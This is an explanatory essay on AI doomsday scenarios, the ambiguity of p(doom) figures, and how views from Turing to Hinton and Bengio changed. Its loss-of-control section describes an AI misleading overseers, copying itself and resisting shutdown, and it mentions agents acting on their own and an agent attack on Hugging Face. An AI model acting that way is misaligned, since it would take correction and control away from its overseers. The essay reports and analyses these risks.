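# How expert opinion on AI doomsday scenarios has changed, and whether worrying about them helps

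## What are AI doomsday scenarios, and what does an expert's "p(doom)" mean?

An AI doomsday scenario is one in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Philosophers call the risk of such a loss, whatever its cause, an existential risk. Novelists and mathematicians have speculated about machines taking over since the nineteenth century, but the subject reached a wide public only in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It reached a far wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger leads research at the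 AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend.

AI experts disagree about this. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe. LeCun considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

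### How it could happen

In the scenario that safety researchers call loss of control, an AI company uses AI systems to do AI research. Each generation helps to build the next, faster than the staff can follow, until the company has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Its aims differ somewhat from the ones its makers intended. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reprints a 2023 passage in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said this could happen because the usual training methods rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. Even without malice, the system has a reason to mislead its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and gather resources, because being switched off would hinder almost any aim it might have. If that works, people can no longer correct, stop or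 replace it, and they survive only if their survival suits its plans. Bengio, quoted in Fortune, compared building such a machine to "creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us".

Sceptics dispute every step of this argument. LeCun, for example, denies that a machine would care about its own survival unless someone built it to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, though Axios reports that some AI agents have recently acted on their own in ways that resemble the early steps towards one.

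In misuse scenarios, the AI does exactly what its user asks. Someone who wants to cause mass death but lacks the skill could use a model to learn, for example, how to design a pathogen or cripple a country's power and water systems. A small group might instead use AI to seize power and keep it for good. Extinction is much harder to cause than a terrible attack, since a weapon would have to reach almost everyone or leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Some researchers still give misuse a lot of weight. The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton told AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, that only around half of the existential risk from AI comes from misaligned systems, with misuse among the other causes.

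Doom could also come slowly, without an attack. Firms, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI because it does the work better and more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. A government that no longer depends on its people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to listen to them. Decades later, people may live comfortably but be unable to change course. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls risks that build up through many small disruptions "accumulative" and sudden ones "decisive". Many people who worry about AI would not count the slow version as doom, because it takes too long or because no one has to die, and this disagreement affects their p(doom) estimates.

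### Where p(doom) comes from

P(doom) borrows its notation from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Its earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that doom sells. The term stayed an in-joke among LessWrong's readers and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared and well-known scientists began to give their own figures. In October 2026, the economist Harford (2026) called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

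P(doom) can only express how strongly a person believes something, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence to calculate it from. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anybody with the same records could redo his sums. People also put numbers on their beliefs about other one-off events, such as elections, but election forecasters can learn from past elections and find out within months whether their forecasts were any good.

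In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) complains that "10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Hinton more or less agrees. He told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it like the odds of a plane crash.

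### What the number leaves out

Even as a gut feeling, a p(doom) has to be the probability of something specific. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists possible meanings: AI killing us within 5 to 10 years, AI killing us within 80 to 200 years, our dying shortly after someone builds human-level AI, our dying shortly after someone builds superintelligence, and about ten more. They vary in outcome, period and conditions. The table gives six published figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Axios gives the figures of Hubinger and of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton's comes from a Guardian report, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the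 technology wiping out humanity* (2024).

| Speaker and year | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | The AI is "badly done" |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI |
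| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None given |

Christiano's two rows show how much p(doom) depends on the outcome in question. His estimate more than doubles when the question changes from mass death to a ruined future. Some people even report a p(doom) of about zero while thinking AI may well kill nearly everyone, because they expect it would keep a few thousand humans for study. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) avoids this ambiguity by saying at the start that he means only extinction by AI, so a takeover that left people alive would not count.

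A person's p(doom) depends on the period it covers. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. Over ten years the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Over a hundred years it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Hardly anyone thinks the yearly risk is constant, but the example shows that the same person could honestly give either figure. The period can also change when someone else reports the estimate. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later writes "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four.

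Estimates of p(doom) are most misleading when speakers leave out the conditions attached to them, which they often do. A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else happens first. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, said in October 2026 that his figure was 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Someone who agreed with that estimate but thought superintelligence had only a 20% chance of ever existing would report 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% (leaving aside other routes to catastrophe). The two would seem to disagree about the danger of superintelligence, when they disagreed only about whether it will be built. In a September 2026 warning quoted by Axios, Christiano said he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", which is a condition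 people can do something about.

A p(doom) depends on what the speaker assumes people will do, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to single figures for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nothing could prevent the catastrophe, another because they think the world could prevent it but won't try. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up on a problem they could have solved. Someone else may give a low number because they think the danger is so obvious that governments are bound to step in, but a government that hears the low number may see no reason to act.

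Defenders of p(doom) say that, despite its flaws, it still separates people who think doom is a serious possibility from people who think it is close to absurd, and that policy views often follow from that difference. The physicist Max Tegmark, a leading campaigner against building superintelligence, puts his above 90%, while the policy analyst Dean Ball, in a debate with him, put his below 0.1%. Agreeing on definitions would not close a gap that large. Small differences can also matter when the stakes are this high. Gowers points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That seems right, and it is a reason to state the number with its terms defined, but it does little to help compare one person's 10% with another's 20% when those terms are missing.

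### Two figures worked through

Bengio is one of the few people who have shown some of their working. In July 2023 he told ABC News in Australia that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The interviewer reported several inputs and spelled out two of them: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Those two alone give

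0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

which is already above 20%. So the calculation must contain at least one more factor, and what remains must multiply to less than 0.8. The natural candidate is the chance that humanity fails to fend off the attack. If a large-scale attack were 80% likely, for example, and defence failed half the time, the product would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or exactly 20%.

The first input deserves the most attention because it concerns timing rather than danger. Assuming that human-level AI has already arrived raises Bengio's estimate from 20% to 40% without changing how dangerous he thinks the technology is. His estimate also combines misuse with loss of control, and it is for a "catastrophic" outcome, which may or may not mean extinction.

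Hinton gave two numbers in one answer when he took questions in June 2024 from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he personally thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was less likely. Taking into account the views of everyone he knew, his estimate was more like 10 to 20%.

Hinton means both numbers. The higher one reflects only his own reasoning, and the lower one, 10–20%, is closer to what he would bet, given that informed colleagues disagree with him. Adjusting for their views is sensible for anyone who wants to be right, but it means the lower figure is no longer an independent opinion. An analyst who averages it with those colleagues' estimates counts their views twice and gives Hinton's own view hardly any weight.

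Press reports have mostly given Hinton's lower range, but not always for the same event. The Guardian reported it as the chance of extinction within three decades. In an interview that TechSpot reported, Hinton gave it as the chance that "these things will take over", which would not necessarily kill anyone, and called it "just a wild guess".

Published lists leave out nearly all of this. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values puts Legg at about 5–50% and dates the figure 23 May 2025, but that is when an editor retrieved the page. Legg gave the answer in 2011, in an emailed interview that appeared on LessWrong. The table also omits the first-year limit, the "badly done" condition and Legg's remark that "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this". A tentative answer from 2011 therefore looks like a recent estimate from a senior figure at a frontier company, one of the firms that build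 the most capable models. Anyone who used the table to trace how expert opinion has changed would date Legg's answer fourteen years too late. Christiano's entry has a smaller error in a footnote, which gives about 20% for human extinction, when he had written that most humans die.

### Who counts as an expert

At least four groups are called experts, and they know different things. Machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, are well placed to judge what current methods can do and where they fail, but much less able to judge how governments would respond or how hard it is to kill eight billion people with a virus.

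Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Christiano study how AI systems deceive, evade oversight and go wrong, and their work is the closest thing to direct evidence on loss of control. But people mostly take up this work because the danger already worries them. Tyler, in his LessWrong comments, also argued that organisations founded to prevent doom will tend to have the highest estimates of it and will raise money in proportion to how likely it seems. This selection effect is a reason to discount the average of their estimates, but not their arguments.

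Company leaders see unreleased models and internal plans that outsiders learn about months later, if ever. They also have products to sell and investors to please. These incentives could push their p(doom) estimates up or down, since talk of extinction can advertise how powerful a product is but can also frighten customers.

Forecasters come from outside the AI field. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a record of accurate predictions on questions whose answers are now known, and they are practised at not being swayed by vivid stories. But those questions were mostly about familiar kinds of events a few months or years away, and nobody knows how well the skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

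No single group of experts covers every part of Bengio's calculation. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive requires expertise in machine learning. Judging whether the AI, or someone using it, would turn on humanity draws partly on AI safety research and partly on the study of terrorism and war. Judging whether the defences would hold requires knowledge of public health, computer security and government, and few of the people who quote a p(doom) have worked in any of these fields.

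## What did leading AI figures think before 2023?

Warnings that machines might take over are older than the field of AI, which got its name in 1956. They came from some of the best mathematicians of the 20th century, but AI researchers mostly ignored them for about fifty years. Around 2014, people who built AI for a living finally started to argue in public about whether the danger was real.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

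Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned about thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. He argued that machines could learn from experience, and that once they began to think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who destroy their machines to prevent this. Turing gave no date and proposed no remedy. Few researchers could have read the talk, because it was published only after his death, in a journal feature for hard-to-find documents.

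Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that people might not be able to stop a machine in time. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Machines act faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, so by the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, it may be too late to switch it off. People therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want. For example, the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped.

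Wiener also considered a machine that learns to fight push-button wars. Generals would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Researchers now call this kind of mismatch the alignment problem.

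I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, explained how machines could far surpass people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An "ultraintelligent machine", which people would now call a superintelligence, would be better than people at designing machines too. It could therefore design a machine cleverer than itself, which could design a cleverer one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

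None of this did much to change what AI researchers worked on. Wiener blamed a popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, which made the danger look impossible. A bigger reason was probably that no system in 1965 was capable enough to escape anyone's control, so a researcher who read Good had no experiment to run. Good also gave the danger only a few sentences in a long monograph that was mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning, and his first sentence said that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

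Good later took that sentence back. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He suspected this because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The dispute of 2014–2016

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a New York Times bestseller (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). His central claim is that intelligence and goals are separate, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a goal nobody should want. In his best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. Such a machine would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

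Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also issued warnings that year, which were easy to dismiss because neither man worked in AI. Stuart Russell is an AI researcher who teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, he restated Wiener's worry in terms of optimisation. If the outcome depends on many variables and the machine's objective includes only some of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values when that helps the objective even slightly. Those others may include something people care about, as in Wiener's factory, where the objective included output but not the owner's bank balance.

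The sceptics' most famous line came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told an interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015) that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

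Ng cited machine translation as evidence for this. Translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans learn very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". When the interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he didn't answer directly.

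The Mars comparison combines a forecast that dangerous AI is very far off with a claim that early work on the danger would achieve nothing. Someone could accept the forecast and reject the claim. It also leaves out that some companies were already trying to build such AI. Demis Hassabis had made an ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google. Russell later replied in his book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

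Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, disputed a different step in the argument. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as writing that the doom stories equate intelligence with autonomy. A chess program can beat every human and still never start a game by itself, which shows that intelligence need not bring independence. But this protects people only if they don't build machines that act on their own, and they have commercial reasons to build them.

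The two camps disagreed mostly about urgency. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a blog post that lists researchers who took the risk seriously, doubts that there was a controversy in the usual sense, since few worriers wanted to halt AI research and few sceptics objected to somebody studying the problem. Ng, for example, repeated the Mars line at a conference in March 2016 and added, as Fortune reported, that he didn't object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". A later survey found the same pattern among AI researchers, many of whom accepted the basic argument but thought other work was more valuable for now.

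### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni then tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent his single question to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts records 80 replies, or 41%. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the 80.

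| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon." He published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in the same magazine, that Etzioni had not asked the people he polled whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom, whom Etzioni meant to refute, had written that experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Etzioni's reasoning would therefore have counted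 both men as unconcerned, though both saw superintelligence as a threat.

People who expect superintelligence at the same time can disagree about how dangerous it will be, so it is a mistake to read a predicted arrival date as a probability of harm. Someone who is sure it will arrive in 40 years and thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone has a p(doom) of 20%, but would give the same date as a colleague who thinks it will be harmless. An early date isn't a sign of worry either, since an optimist might expect superintelligence to cure cancer in 15 years. How soon people need to start work depends on both the date and how long the work will take. Dafoe and Russell added that anyone who ignores dangers more than 25 years away should, by the same reasoning, ignore climate change.

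Of the four answers, only "never" comes close to showing a lack of concern, at least about superintelligence, and a quarter of respondents chose it. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could just as fairly have reported in his headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Etzioni's critics did not have strong evidence either. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". But only 29 of the 100 replied, and the 15% includes outcomes far milder than extinction. In 2016 nobody had good data on how many AI researchers feared a catastrophe. Etzioni responded that he and his critics still differed on many details and that "time will tell". He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who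 compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### Two early reversals

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, but in the late 1990s he wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far cleverer than ours would work out which, and act on it. He concluded that a superintelligence would do good by default, and that delaying it over worries about its ethics would delay that good.

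Eliezer Yudkowsky once believed that a superintelligence would behave well simply because it was intelligent, but a thought experiment changed his mind in the early 2000s. In it, a gnome sits at the start of the decision procedure of a superintelligence that maximises something valuable, and changes every "maximise" to "minimise". The altered machine is just as intelligent but does the opposite, so someone has to build the good aims in. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was Yudkowsky's attempt to work out how. According to his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), the full shock came in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out.

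The gnome example shows that a brilliant machine with terrible aims is possible. It doesn't show how likely one is, because engineers don't install gnomes in real machines. Yudkowsky changed his mind based on an argument alone, since no AI system in 2002 could have shown him how often ordinary methods go wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, first heard the argument in 2007 but took much longer to act on it. He never thought it was absurd, and in an early post on GiveWell's blog he called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and thought it a shame that many people laughed them off. But he did not want donors to fund the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, and he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

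Karnofsky's main technical objection was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it plans a route, better than any person could, and then shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky saw no reason why very powerful AI could not work the same way. Some readers replied that approving a plan is no safeguard if the plan is too complicated to understand. One, a systems administrator, wrote that whenever a program gave him reliable answers, he let it act on its own so that it would stop bothering him.

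The experts' silence influenced Karnofsky most, though. He thought that if the danger were real, computer scientists with relevant knowledge would be saying so. He took their silence to mean that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to spell them out. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describe how he gave up this belief. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it.

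Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, found it very close to what the Institute had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed with its main point, many researchers seemed to find the ideas new, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

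He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, was advancing quickly and seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning systems were also much harder to inspect than he had assumed. In 2016 he called AI risk "an outstanding philanthropic opportunity" and made it a major priority of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run.

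Karnofsky's unusually candid account shows that his change of mind had much to do with people. One reason he lists is that over the same years he had grown fonder of effective altruism, the movement that had introduced him to the argument. He had also learnt that the experts had no decisive reply to it. That is a good reason to stop deferring to them but only weak evidence that the danger is real, because an argument can go unanswered when nobody has looked at it closely. Karnofsky himself concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

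### Who was right about the pace of AI?

Both sides misjudged how fast AI would advance, usually in opposite directions. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by December 2026. He also guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost might be enough to make it ultraintelligent. AI companies have multiplied their spending many times since their models began to match ordinary people on a wide range of tests, and they still haven't built an ultraintelligent machine.

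He was much more accurate about the method. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn language and meaning through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. This roughly describes how today's leading models work, though he made the prediction when computers still had trouble with chess.

Later worriers expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive. In the abstract of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom said he would outline a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which ends in about seven years. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Both forecasts sounded bold at the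 time but look reasonable now. The Singularity Institute was less accurate about who would build advanced AI. Karnofsky recalled that its staff thought they might create general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, but the work has taken vast data centres and many billions of dollars.

Ng's forecast has proved the least accurate. He cited machine translation as evidence that human-level AI was far away, but within a few years neural networks were translating fluently. Today's systems write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He was partly right that new ideas were needed, since modern language models are built on the transformer, a network design that appeared in 2017. But that was only two years after his interview, and most of the later progress has come from training similar networks with more data and computing power. His observation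 about learning still holds, since models are trained on vastly more text than any person reads, but this has limited them less than he expected.

Etzioni had a similar surprise. In 2016 he told Inverse that his institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam, and that no team had scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. In 2019 his institute's program scored above 90% on such questions. His distinction between intelligence and autonomy is also much less reassuring now that companies sell AI agents that act for hours with little supervision.

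The AAAI Fellows' predictions have been more accurate than either man's. None of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without it. The 54 who answered "more than 25 years" will be wrong only if someone builds it before March 2041.

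## Why did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their minds, and where do they stand now?

Until the winter of 2022–23, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agreed with most of the AAAI Fellows in Etzioni's poll that machines smarter than people were decades away. Hinton had estimated 30 to 50 years, according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*. Bengio had estimated decades to centuries. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about six months later both men were warning the public about the technology they had spent their careers on. They have explained their reasons at length, so others can check them.

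### Hinton's case that digital minds are better

According to MIT Sloan, Hinton long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain and assumed that making them more brain-like would make them smarter. In early 2023 he decided he had this backwards. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

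Comparing how brains and computers share what they learn changed Hinton's mind. An artificial neural network stores its knowledge in a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its parts influence one another. Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so engineers can load the same weights onto a thousand machines and get identical networks. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies are identical again and each has learned from data that only the others processed.

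Brains can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths. A brain learns by adjusting the connections between its own neurons, and no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. In the abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger brain can only learn to mimic what an older one says and does, and Hinton calls this process, education, "slow and painful". He told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune reported, that digital copies are like 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

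Bengio, who credits Hinton with the argument, adds that speech carries about 39 bits a second. A full set of changes to a network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, comes to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending it to another copy of the network would take about 13,000 years at the speed of speech and 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit data-centre link. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because most of those bits carry very little knowledge, while a good sentence can teach a lot to someone who already knows the subject. But the link is ten billion times faster, so the copies could still share knowledge faster than people do even if a great deal of the data were wasted.

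Hinton's argument about learning is strong. Noema paraphrases him as concluding from it that digital computation will "one day prevail" over biological computation, but that conclusion needs more support. Copies of a model mostly pool what they learn while a company is training it, and copies that chat with customers don't normally update each other as they go. Being better at gathering knowledge also doesn't show that a machine would reason well with it or that it would harm people.

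### From smarter to dangerous

Hinton argues that smarter AI could be dangerous because of the subgoals it would adopt. Any system that plans has to break its task into smaller ones. An AI agent told to book a cheap holiday, for example, must first find flights and get access to a credit card. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining control of money, computers or people, help with almost any task, so a good enough planner will tend to adopt them unasked.

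*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example Hinton gave in a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that the people asking wanted a better world to live in, so they probably didn't mean for it to kill them.

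In the paperclip story and others like it, a brilliant machine follows a foolish instruction to the letter. Hinton expects that sort of misunderstanding to become less common as machines improve, which concedes quite a lot to the sceptics. But a system can know exactly what people meant without aiming for their welfare. Hinton says that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have been given, and that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

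Hinton's argument gives a reason to expect some pressure towards taking control, but its weak point is that it gives no way to calculate how much. A subgoal can be useful without being worth the effort. For example, an agent with a small task and an hour to do it gains little by taking over a data centre. Developers can also reward a system for letting people interrupt it. LeCun goes further and thinks people will stay in charge because they build the machines.

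### From Google to the Senate

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details, and that he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business. He later said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that he left to "blow the whistle". Giving up a senior job makes his warning more credible, but it was a smaller sacrifice because he was ready to stop the work anyway.

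At the time, Hinton saw a problem but had no solution. He told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because bad actors could misuse it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He described himself to The New Yorker as "a kind of latecomer" to worrying about the risks. He thought it was reasonable for a layperson to wish that AI would go away, but said it wouldn't because it was too useful.

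At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that people will not be able to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves, any more than three-year-olds could control an adult who worked for them. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" instead. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune. A mother and her baby were the only example he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

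Hinton's mother-and-baby comparison describes success without explaining how to achieve it. Mothers' instincts evolved over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train a dependable equivalent into a neural network. A baby also has limited control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Under Hinton's plan, people would survive and probably be well looked after, but they would no longer be in charge, which some people would consider a disaster in itself.

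By September 2026, Hinton was spending more time on politics. He joined calls to slow AI down, while repeating that experts were only guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). On 16 September he spoke at a private Senate briefing for both parties. The other speakers were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

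In the same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but one colleague objected and blocked the attempt. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN a "kill switch" would not work in the long run. This fits his subgoal argument, since a capable AI that could not finish its task once switched off would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

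He wants the government to have independent experts test models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration makes companies show that a medicine is safe. Ma reports that the senators responded well to this comparison. Hinton thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, which is slightly at odds with his support for a slowdown. He called the AI companies' own offers to slow down better than nothing but not good enough.

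### Bengio's winter

Bengio had known the arguments about loss of control for more than a decade. He supervised David Krueger, a student who was already very worried, and he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. In his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood Russell's case intellectually but carried on with his work.

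Many AI researchers shared Bengio's reasons for this. The systems in his laboratory worked so poorly that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit from AI long before anyone built a dangerous system. He also thought a human-level system would probably work so differently from the systems of the time that nobody could yet design safety measures for it, which is close to Andrew Ng's point about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio did take other harms seriously. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI and supported rules against discrimination and autonomous weapons.

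When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how seldom it failed. Then GPT-4 did noticeably better at deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he had argued in his papers would need new ingredients. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had mostly just used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply the missing ingredients. He therefore decided that his earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" for human-level AI was wrong. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, with 90% confidence.

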